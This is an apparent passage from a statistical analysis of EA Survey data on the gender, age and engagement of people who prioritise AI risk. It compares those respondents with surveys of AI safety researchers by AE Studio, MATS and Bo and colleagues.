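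A modest gap in opinion between demographic groups changes the make-up of the respondents who rate AI the top priority very little. In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men. Hypothetical rates of 37% among men and 30% among others would be consistent with the overall figure of 35%. Out of 1,000 respondents, about 255 of the 688 men and 94 of the 312 others would then rate AI top. Men would make up 73% of that group, four percentage points more than their share of the sample. If the same two rates applied to White respondents and everyone else, the White share would rise from 75% to 79%.

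The result depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. Men's rate is 1.2 times that of others in the hypothetical example, but in 2018 it was 2.4 times that of women. *EA Survey 2018 Series* puts men at 67% of respondents and women at 29%, so men were 70% of the two groups combined. The formula then gives men as about 85% of the men and women who rated AI top, or between five and six men for every woman. If the sample were random, the 95% interval for men's share would run from roughly 81% to 88%.

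The makeup of the group that prioritises AI also depends on the cutoff used to define it. Men are taller than women on average, but the sex imbalance is much greater among people over 190 cm than among people over 165 cm. Similarly, a given difference in average opinion has more effect on the makeup of the group that rates AI top than on that of the larger group that rates it top or near-top.

The next table applies this to the 2024 sample under three assumptions about the gap between men and everyone else. Opinions in each group are assumed to be normally distributed with the same spread. The rates are hypothetical, chosen to match the published totals of 35% and 70%.

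| Gap in average opinion | Rate AI top (men / others) | Men's share of this group | Rate AI top or near-top (men / others) | Men's share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% / 35% | 69% | 70% / 70% | 69% |
| A fifth of a standard deviation | 37% / 30% | 73% | 72% / 65% | 71% |
| Same as between men and women in 2018 (0.57 standard deviations) | 41% / 21% | 81% | 76% / 56% | 75% |

Even if the gap were as large as in 2018, men would make up only 75% of those who rate AI as a top or near-top priority. This group now includes most of the sample, so its gender balance can't easily differ much from the whole sample's. The gender balance of those who rate AI as the top priority is much less certain.

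### What the regressions found

The regression models are the main evidence on whether the 2018 gap has persisted. They are hard to compare because the survey team changed both the outcome and the predictors from year to year.

| Survey | Outcome | Gender | Age | Race | Involvement in EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI as the top cause | Women less likely | Younger people more likely | Added little to early models | EA Forum and LessWrong members more likely |
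| 2019 | AI rating | Not among the largest effects | Not among the largest effects | Not among the largest effects | LessWrong members' odds of a top rating 2.5 times as high |
| 2020 | Longtermist and neartermist scores | Non-male respondents higher on neartermist causes; little gap on longtermist causes among the more engaged | Not in the model | Not in the model | More engaged people higher on longtermist causes |
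| 2022 | Longtermist score minus neartermist score | Men higher | Younger people higher | White people slightly higher | Highly engaged people higher |
| 2024 | AI rating | No notable effect reported | No notable effect reported | No notable effect reported | Highly engaged people higher |
| 2024 | Share of resources for longtermist causes | Men marginally higher | No notable effect reported | No notable effect reported | Highly engaged people higher |

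The results for 2020 and 2022 are weaker evidence about AI than they appear, because they describe scores that average several causes. Jamie E and Moss found that men in 2022 more strongly preferred longtermist over neartermist causes, and that men gave lower ratings to global poverty and mental health, the two causes that make up the neartermist score. Men could therefore have shown this stronger preference even if they rated AI the same as women did. The appendix to their report charts the predictors for individual causes, but the text gives no coefficient for gender and AI.

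The 2020 results fit this explanation. Non-male respondents rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement, but the two groups rated longtermist causes similarly at the higher levels. This similarity could mean that engagement brings people's views together, or that women who are sceptical of longtermist causes tend to become less involved or leave.

AI has also become less typical of the longtermist causes. Its average rating rose between 2022 and 2024 while biosecurity's fell, so a longtermist score that averages the two would hide some of the change and cannot replace an AI rating. Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good also fell slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In the discussion of the 2024 results, one reader questioned whether AI belongs with longtermist causes, since many people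 expect it to become dangerous within ten years. Moss replied that people who rate AI higher do give longtermist causes a considerably larger share of resources, so the two are clearly related.

In 2024 the team modelled the AI rating directly, using age, year of first involvement, student status, high engagement, and whether the respondent was White or a man. The team highlighted only engagement as a predictor of AI ratings. Women and non-binary people rated climate change and mental health higher than men did. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that they also rated global poverty higher, and describes the demographic effects as small compared with the effect of engagement.

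The gender gap on AI has probably narrowed since 2018, because a gap as large as that year's would not normally be called small. A gap of a fifth of a standard deviation would fit Ballan's description. On that basis, men probably made up between 69% and the mid-70s of the people who rated AI the top priority in 2024. This estimate is inferred from a brief description, and the actual rates for men and women would show whether it is right.

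### Why a regression cannot replace a table

Regression adjusts for other traits, but the make-up of the group that prioritises AI risk depends on raw differences, whatever their cause. If men rated AI higher only because they were more likely to be LessWrong members, a model that included LessWrong membership would show no effect of gender, even though the people who prioritise AI would still be disproportionately male.

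The models for 2018 and 2019 have this problem because they included membership of several online communities. One of these, LessWrong, was strongly linked to both gender and AI ratings. The respondents it referred in 2014 were disproportionately men, and in 2019 its members' odds of rating AI top were 2.5 times those of non-members (interval 1.8 to 3.4). In the 2019 regression, gender was not among the largest predictors of AI ratings, but a simple comparison in the same report showed that men rated AI significantly higher than women did.

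The 2024 model did not include these memberships, and adjusting for engagement hides much less of the gender difference. Suppose that 57% of men and 52% of others are highly engaged, about the difference found in 2020. Suppose also that 45% of highly engaged people and 23% of the rest rate AI top, regardless of gender. Then 36% of men and 34% of others would rate AI top, and men's share of the people who do so would be less than a percentage point above their share of the sample.

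The models also explain little of the variation in people's priorities. The best 2018 model had a pseudo-R² of 0.17, where 0 means that the predictors don't help and 1 is a perfect fit. The 2019 models of individual cause ratings explained between 2% and 11% of the variation. People who prioritise AI can still differ as a group from other respondents. In 2018, men were about 85% of the men and women who rated AI top, even though gender was a poor predictor of any one person's choice and more than three quarters of men did not rate AI top.

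*Analysis Details*, the technical notes to the 2018 report, explains that the team left non-binary people out of the gender comparison because there were too few of them. The team also excluded from the main model 403 people who had chosen more than one top cause, although including them barely changed the gender result.

### Engagement, age and other traits

People who prioritise AI differ most reliably from other respondents in their level of engagement. The 2022 figures give an idea of the size of the difference, though they cover longtermist causes in general. Jamie E and Moss found that 47% of highly engaged respondents and 26% of the rest gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause and to no neartermist cause. Since 55% of the sample was highly engaged, these figures imply that about 69% of the people with this rating pattern were highly engaged.

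One reader of that report objected that the engagement scale favours people with jobs in the movement. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but pointed out that other measures show the same pattern. For example, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which doesn't require a job in the movement, also preferred longtermist causes more strongly than other respondents did.

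It is less clear whether engagement leads people to prioritise AI risk. Answers from the 184 matched respondents suggest that people may come to take the risk more seriously as they read and talk about it. But people who disagree with the movement's focus may also become less involved. In 2019, a difference over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in effective altruism during the previous year. Either process would make highly engaged people more likely to prioritise AI risk.

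People who prioritise AI may also be slightly younger than other respondents. In 2018, younger respondents were more likely to choose AI as their top cause and older ones to choose climate change. In 2022, older people gave lower longtermist scores and higher ratings to global poverty and mental health. The 2024 analysis did not highlight any effect of age on AI ratings, and no report gives the average age of people who prioritise AI.

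The evidence is mixed on whether people who have been involved in effective altruism for longer are more likely to prioritise AI risk. Hurford and Barnett found that people who had heard of effective altruism by 2013 were about evenly split on whether AI was a top or near-top priority in 2017, while later arrivals were less favourable. In 2022, people who had joined more recently gave slightly higher ratings to most causes, after adjustment for engagement and other traits. Newcomers may be less engaged on average, which would explain why they were less favourable to AI in the unadjusted 2017 comparison.

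The surveys show little sign of a large difference by race or education. *Analysis Details* reports that neither added much to the early models for 2018. In 2022, white respondents had a slightly stronger preference for longtermist causes, but they also rated neartermist causes slightly lower, so this result has the same weakness as the one for gender. Being a student made little difference in 2022 or 2024.

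Attitudes to risk may explain part of the gender and age differences. In 2022, men were more likely than others to agree with four ideas:

- They are comfortable supporting projects with a low chance of a very large impact.
- They accept being roughly risk-neutral, even if this makes it more likely that they achieve nothing.
- The very long-term future matters most.
- Most of the value in the future will come from the experiences of digital minds.

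Older respondents were less likely to agree with these ideas, and highly engaged respondents were more likely to. Respondents who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher, but agreement was much more weakly linked to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. Some of the demographic differences may therefore come from how people respond to uncertain arguments with very high stakes, which have been central to the case for prioritising AI.

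## Respondents who work on AI risk, compared with samples of safety researchers

No published EA Survey table gives the gender, age or race of people who work on AI risk. The closest figures, which cover research careers and jobs at EA organisations, suggest opposite conclusions. Surveys that recruited safety researchers directly are small, and their results conflict. One from early 2024 found almost nine men for every woman among alignment researchers, while a large training programme has recently selected about two and a half men for every woman, close to the ratio in the EA Survey.

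### Research careers and jobs at EA organisations

In the 2024 EA Survey, 18.5% of respondents chose research as the main way they hope to have an impact through their career. The figure was 20.2% for men and 14% for women. Men outnumbered women in the whole sample by 2.6 to 1, so these rates imply about 3.8 men for every woman among those who chose research. Men were also significantly more likely than women to choose research in 2022.

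Staff at EA organisations differ from other respondents in the opposite direction, with 36.9% of them women or non-binary, compared with 29.1% of everyone else. Differences in career strategy may explain this. Women were more likely than men to choose building organisations (13% against 7.8%), building the community (8.5% against 5%) and communication (7.5% against 4.1%), and EA organisations employ many people to do this work.

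Neither result is specific to AI safety, because both cover every cause. Respondents to the career strategy question were also describing a plan, which an undergraduate can have without a research job. The figure for EA organisations probably leaves out most safety researchers at universities and AI companies.

A safety research group with roots in the movement belongs in both categories, so we might expect it to have more men than the survey average based on one figure and fewer based on the other. The survey team could settle this by counting employed respondents who do research and work on AI, if the survey asked which cause people work on, as it did in 2019.

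### How many people worked on AI in 2019

In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used the 2019 survey answers to estimate how much of the movement's labour went to each cause. Among respondents at engagement level 5, AI had the largest share of work, at 18%, followed by movement building at 15%. Animal welfare had 10% and global poverty 6%. He applied these shares to an estimate of the number of highly engaged people in the community, which gave about 430 people working on AI.

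The 18% is a share of answers, not of people, because respondents could name several causes and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. Suppose five people work only on AI and five others work on both AI and movement building. They give 15 answers, ten for AI, so AI's share is 67% even though all ten people work on it. If respondents named 1.5 causes on average, about 27% of them would have named AI.

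Todd also made a mistake about engagement levels, which he corrected in October 2021. He had taken 2,300 as the number of people at level 5, but it was the estimate for levels 4 and 5 together. He had checked the answers from level 4 and found them very similar to those from level 5, though slightly less focused on longtermist causes, so applying 18% to both levels combined still gives a little over 400 people. However, some of them are less involved than he first thought and may be less likely to work on AI full-time.

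The size of the community is also uncertain. The figure of 2,300 is based on the assumption that 40% of highly engaged people took the survey. The same calculation gives about 330 people working on AI if the response rate was 50%, and about 560 if it was 30%.

Readers of the estimate pointed out other problems. Many people who said they worked on movement building were probably volunteers who ran a local group in their spare time. Moss suspected that the figure for mental health included ordinary psychologists, because only about 5% of the work reported by staff at EA organisations was on mental health. He thought this was less of a problem for causes more specific to the movement. AI probably falls in between, since a machine learning engineer who does no safety work could plausibly say she works on AI.

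Even a perfect count from 2019 would be badly out of date. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, neither of which existed then, together posted 468 AI safety and security jobs in three years, according to Zurek's analysis of job advertisements. That is more than Todd's estimate for the whole movement. The 2020 EA Survey dropped the question about which cause people work on, and no later breakdown has been found.

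The respondents to the 2019 survey also gave their gender, age and race, so the survey team could break down those who worked on AI by these traits. This would produce the first direct demographic figures on AI workers within the movement. Todd's estimate does not include such a breakdown.

### AE Studio's paired surveys

The closest direct comparison comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research. In early 2024 it ran two similar surveys, one of technical alignment researchers and one of EA community members who did not work on technical alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the survey of researchers.

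AE Studio recruited almost all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It donated $40 for each eligible participant to a charity of their choice. Researchers were eligible if they currently had a grant to do alignment research, and EA respondents were eligible if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

| | EA community members | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
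| Respondents | about 250 | about 125 |
| Men for every woman | about 2 | almost 9 |
| Age | most over 30 | most under 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | about 65% | about 40% |
| Politically progressive | about 80% | about 55% |

The two groups differ on every trait in the table, especially gender, so a survey of one would describe the other poorly. The EA respondents are fairly similar to those in the 2024 EA Survey, who had a median age of 31. Their gender ratio of 2 to 1 is a little lower than the EA Survey's 2.6 to 1, but a random sample of 250 people could just about differ by that much by chance.

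AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers from its EA sample, which made some difference between the groups more likely. If those researchers are mostly men, excluding them raises the share of women among the EA respondents. This effect should be small. If one in 20 members of the community were an alignment researcher, and nine in ten of those were men, leaving them out would lower a ratio of 2.6 men to each woman to about 2.5.

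### Objections to the sample of researchers

One reader, who started the survey but did not finish it, doubted that the respondents were the people most readers would think of as "alignment researchers". He expected busy and experienced people to ignore a questionnaire from a little-known company, which would leave a sample of mainly junior people, many without a full-time job in the field.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents named around two dozen employers and programmes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. AE Studio also argued that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work, or $160 an hour, should have made the survey worthwhile even for well-paid people who give to charity.

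This reply shows that the sample included some established researchers, but not that it included them in the right proportion. A single respondent was enough to put OpenAI on the list. The donation may also have attracted some people much more than others. Another reader heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. He wasn't sure that he counted as an alignment researcher, but he took the survey to earn the camp a donation because it was short of money.

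The donations suggest that others did the same. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations from the researchers' survey, more than any other organisation. AE Studio pointed out that only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, and that its public appeal for funds might explain its popularity. But past participants might not have counted themselves as involved, so many respondents could still have been recruited through the camp's network.

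Judging by the number of donations, only about three quarters of the researchers and two thirds of the EA respondents (164 of about 250) were eligible, assuming each eligible person earned one donation. AE Studio generally kept everyone in its analysis and reported that stricter criteria did not change its main results. It also released the anonymised answers and a tool for filtering them.

Some answers vary with seniority. The reader who had come through AI Safety Camp used the tool to compare researchers who had published a paper with those who had not. About 55% of the published researchers supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of the unpublished ones.

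The objection may strengthen the gender result. If the sample has too many junior people, and junior people are more often women, the ratio of men to women among established researchers would be higher than 9 to 1. There is some evidence that newcomers are more often women. AE Studio found a ratio nearer 5 to 1, presumably among the newest people, when it split the sample at six months of experience, and about 8 to 1 when it split at a year. But only about 30 respondents had a year's experience or less, so these ratios depend on a handful of women.

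Figures from MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research, support the same conclusion. In winter 2023–24 it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, with about four men for every woman among the scholars and 12 among the mentors. Twenty people can't be split 12 to 1, so the mentor ratio must leave some out. It most likely describes 12 men and one woman, in which case one more woman would have halved it.

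The age result is much more vulnerable to the objection. A survey that attracts junior people will find that researchers are young, whatever the actual range of ages in the field. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that, in a survey of AI researchers in general, 8.7% of respondents were 25 or younger and 59.5% were between 26 and 35. If ages were spread evenly within the second group, about a third of those respondents were under 30, compared with more than half of AE Studio's sample. Safety researchers may be younger than AI researchers as a whole, but recruiting respondents through forums and training programmes could produce the same difference.

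### The dispute over the EA sample

AE Studio also reported that its EA respondents considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare, although they expected other members of the community to put AI first. Moss objected that Rethink Priorities' larger surveys showed the opposite among the most involved people. In those surveys, more than 500 staff of EA organisations and more than 800 people doing direct work prioritised AI and biosecurity above other causes.

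AE Studio answered that its respondents were almost all highly engaged and that it had asked a different question. Someone can call every cause "very promising" but must be more selective about which should get the most resources. Moss replied that the EA Survey contained more highly engaged people than AE Studio's survey, so high engagement could not explain the difference. AE Studio agreed that Rethink Priorities' results were the better guide to how people would divide resources.

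Excluding alignment researchers probably contributed to the disagreement. Another reader had warned that leaving them out would tilt the EA sample away from people who care about AI. Of the 164 donations from EA respondents, 74 (45%) went to four animal welfare funds and organisations, while animal welfare accounted for only 10% of the work in Todd's figures. People may donate to causes they don't work on, and their choices depended on the options AE Studio offered, but a gap this large suggests that animal welfare workers were also overrepresented.

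AE Studio's EA sample therefore does not represent the whole movement well. The EA Survey is a better starting point for comparing the two groups' gender balance, because it is much larger and does not exclude anyone for working on AI.

### How much selection would connect the two ratios

Suppose that all alignment researchers came from the population that answers the EA Survey. The ratio of men to women among them would equal the ratio in the survey multiplied by how much more likely men are than women to become alignment researchers:

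researchers' ratio = (68.8 / 26.3) × (men's chance of entering / women's chance of entering)

The survey's ratio of men to women is 2.6. For the ratio among alignment researchers to be 9, men in the movement would have to be about 3.4 times as likely as women to become alignment researchers. If 10% of the men did, for example, 2.9% of the women would.

This figure is imprecise because the sample included only 125 researchers. A ratio of 9 to 1 means about 12 or 13 of them were women. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for women's share would run from about 6% to 17%, or between 5 and 16 men for every woman. Men would then have to be about two to six times as likely as women to enter the field. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two surveys, but AE Studio's recruitment method could.

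Differences between men and women in the EA Survey could account for some of this selection. Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to choose a research career in 2024, and 2.4 times as likely to rate AI the top priority in 2018. If these two were independent, men would be about 3.5 times as likely as women to do both, almost exactly the required figure.

This close match is partly luck, because the gap in AI ratings has probably narrowed since 2018. If men are now only 1.2 times as likely as women to rate AI top, the two differences together give a factor of about 1.7. Something else would then have to double men's relative likelihood of entering. Technical training is an obvious candidate. MATS suggested that the most technical research topics attract men because those topics draw on fields such as software engineering and physics, which it estimated to be around 80% male.

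The calculation assumes that researchers came from the movement, but many may have come from ordinary AI research, which is already very male. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 85.3% of the AI researchers who answered the question on gender were men and 10.4% were women, a ratio of 8.2 to 1. Men would have to be only 1.1 times as likely as women to move into alignment to raise that ratio to 9 to 1, a difference far too small to detect in a sample of 125.

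Researchers may therefore have come mostly from the EA movement, with strong selection by gender along the way, or mostly from AI research, with almost no such selection. The 9 to 1 gender ratio is consistent with both.

### Newer figures from a training programme

MATS now provides the largest set of gender figures for people entering safety research. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) gives the gender of applicants to the latest four cohorts and of those mentors considered good enough to accept. The ratios below are calculated from its counts.

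| Cohort | Applicants (men / women) | Men for every woman | Met the mentors' standard (men / women) | Men for every woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 / 126 | 3.0 | 31 / 14 | 2.2 |
| 8.0 | 597 / 228 | 2.6 | 42 / 12 | 3.5 |
| 9.0 | 484 / 205 | 2.4 | 45 / 21 | 2.1 |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918 / 430 | 2.1 | 76 / 30 | 2.5 |

Across the four cohorts, 194 men and 77 women met the mentors' standard, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. This is almost the same as the EA Survey's 2.6 to 1 and far below AE Studio's 9 to 1. Women were 28% of these men and women (95% interval roughly 23% to 34%), so the difference from AE Studio's sample is much too large to be random sampling error.

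Selection by mentors hardly changed the gender balance. Overall, 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants met the standard. In the summer of 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with a more centralised process that hid some details about applicants, but this did not clearly change the balance either.

MATS used a substitute measure of the mentors' standard for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, and its totals may double-count people who applied more than once. The summer 2026 figures cover only the 1,373 of about 2,200 applicants who completed an application and gave their gender. Correcting these problems seems unlikely to change a ratio of 9 to 1 into 2.5 to 1.

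More plausibly, the field's newest members differ from earlier ones. The ratio among MATS applicants was 4.6 to 1 in winter 2023–24, around the time of AE Studio's survey, and 2.6 to 1 in the next cohort. It then rose slightly before falling to 2.1 to 1. Such a large drop between consecutive cohorts probably reflects where MATS advertised as well as who wanted to work in the field. But the ratio has stayed well below 4.6 to 1 in all five cohorts since.

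If the newcomers stay, they could change the field's gender balance quickly. If women were 10% of researchers in early 2024, and the field then doubled in size with women making up 28% of those who joined, women would now be 19% of the field. Nobody has published the numbers needed to check this, and MATS fellows may leave safety research at different rates after the programme ends.

MATS's analysts warn that their results on race are harder to interpret because most of the groups are small and many applicants to cohort 9.0 have no race recorded.

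### Technical research and governance

The type of research could also explain part of the difference between MATS and AE Studio. AE Studio surveyed only technical alignment researchers, but MATS also has tracks in policy, strategy and technical governance, which deal with how governments and companies should control AI.

Women seem to be more common in governance than in technical work. MATS compared the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts. Interest in AI governance skewed most towards women, and interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, skewed most towards men. In the 2024 EA Survey, women were also somewhat more likely than men to choose government and policy as their career strategy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

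Governance probably can't explain the whole gap in the share of women between MATS and AE Studio's sample. If a quarter of the people who met the MATS mentors' standard were in governance, and half of these were women, women would still make up 21% of the technical group, about twice their share in AE Studio's sample. MATS could report the actual figures, since it knows which tracks people applied for.

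How large a part governance plays in the field as a whole depends on who counts as a safety researcher. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who considered their work relevant to AI safety or ethics. Of these, 32 did mainly technical research, 25 worked on governance, 26 studied how AI affects people and society, and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory.

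If a field had 32 technical researchers for every 25 governance researchers, and women were 10% of the technical researchers and half of the governance researchers, women would be 27% of the field, about the same as in the EA Survey. If women were only a third of the governance researchers, they would be 20% of the field. A survey of "AI safety" could therefore accurately measure a ratio of men to women close to 9 to 1 or below 3 to 1, depending on whether it included governance.

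Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI and had some research record. They also searched for people who had written influential papers, giving priority to areas underrepresented in their sample. This made it easier to compare disciplines, but the sample can't be used to estimate how many people work in each.

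The survey reports education and location, but not gender or age. Of the 93 researchers, 68% had a PhD or were studying for one, compared with 16% in the 2019 EA Survey, which also counted unfinished degrees. Bo and colleagues' sample was also more experienced than AE Studio's. Around 85% had done AI-related research for at least two years, while about 40% of AE Studio's researchers had been involved in alignment for that long.

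The location figures are closer to those in the EA Survey. In Bo and colleagues' sample, 47% worked in North America and 44% in Europe, compared with about 39% and 45% of EA Survey respondents in 2024. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a conference attracts people who can travel to it and the authors were based in Canada.

The education and location figures both reflect where Bo and colleagues found respondents. About 71% worked or studied at universities, and seven of the 93 worked in industry. A survey of safety staff at AI companies might find far fewer PhDs. Education levels can also be very different elsewhere in the field, as 48% of MATS scholars in winter 2023–24 were still studying for a degree.

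### How many safety researchers identify with effective altruism

Even a perfect survey of people in the effective altruism movement who work on AI safety would describe only the part of the field that identifies with the movement. There is no known figure from 2025 or 2026 for how large that part is. Bo and colleagues do not report whether their respondents identify with effective altruism, and neither does the MATS analysis.

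AE Studio's paired surveys don't show how many alignment researchers also belong to the EA movement, because they deliberately separated the two groups. When a reader asked about the overlap, the company replied that EA respondents reported much less involvement in alignment than the researchers did. That shows the separation worked, but it doesn't measure the overlap. AE Studio added that it had probably found the two groups through completely different channels, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it recruited almost everyone through LessWrong and the EA Forum. Researchers who use those sites are more likely than others to have some connection to the movement, so an estimate of the overlap from this sample would probably be too high.

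The overlap has probably shrunk since Todd made his estimate. One reader of that estimate contrasted global health, which already had a huge workforce outside the movement, with AI risk, where the movement's priorities differed from those of most others in the field. That would have made the movement's members a larger share of the AI risk workforce than of the global health workforce. Since then, governments and large companies have hired safety staff. Bo and colleagues also write that critics objected to AI safety's close ties with effective altruism, and that the field later broadened to include topics such as technical governance and the safety of whole systems.

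Personal contacts may slow this change. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants' chances more than any other kind of reference. Applicants who already know someone in the field therefore have an advantage, and EA conferences and local groups are one way to make such contacts. But a colleague with no ties to EA can also provide such a reference.

The accuracy of any demographic estimate based on the EA Survey depends on how many safety researchers identify with effective altruism. Suppose that women are 25% of the safety researchers who identify with the movement and 10% of those who do not. If 80% of researchers identify with it, women make up 22% of the field. If only 20% do, women make up 13%, and the EA Survey would show 25%, nearly twice the true share, even if every safety researcher in the movement answered it.
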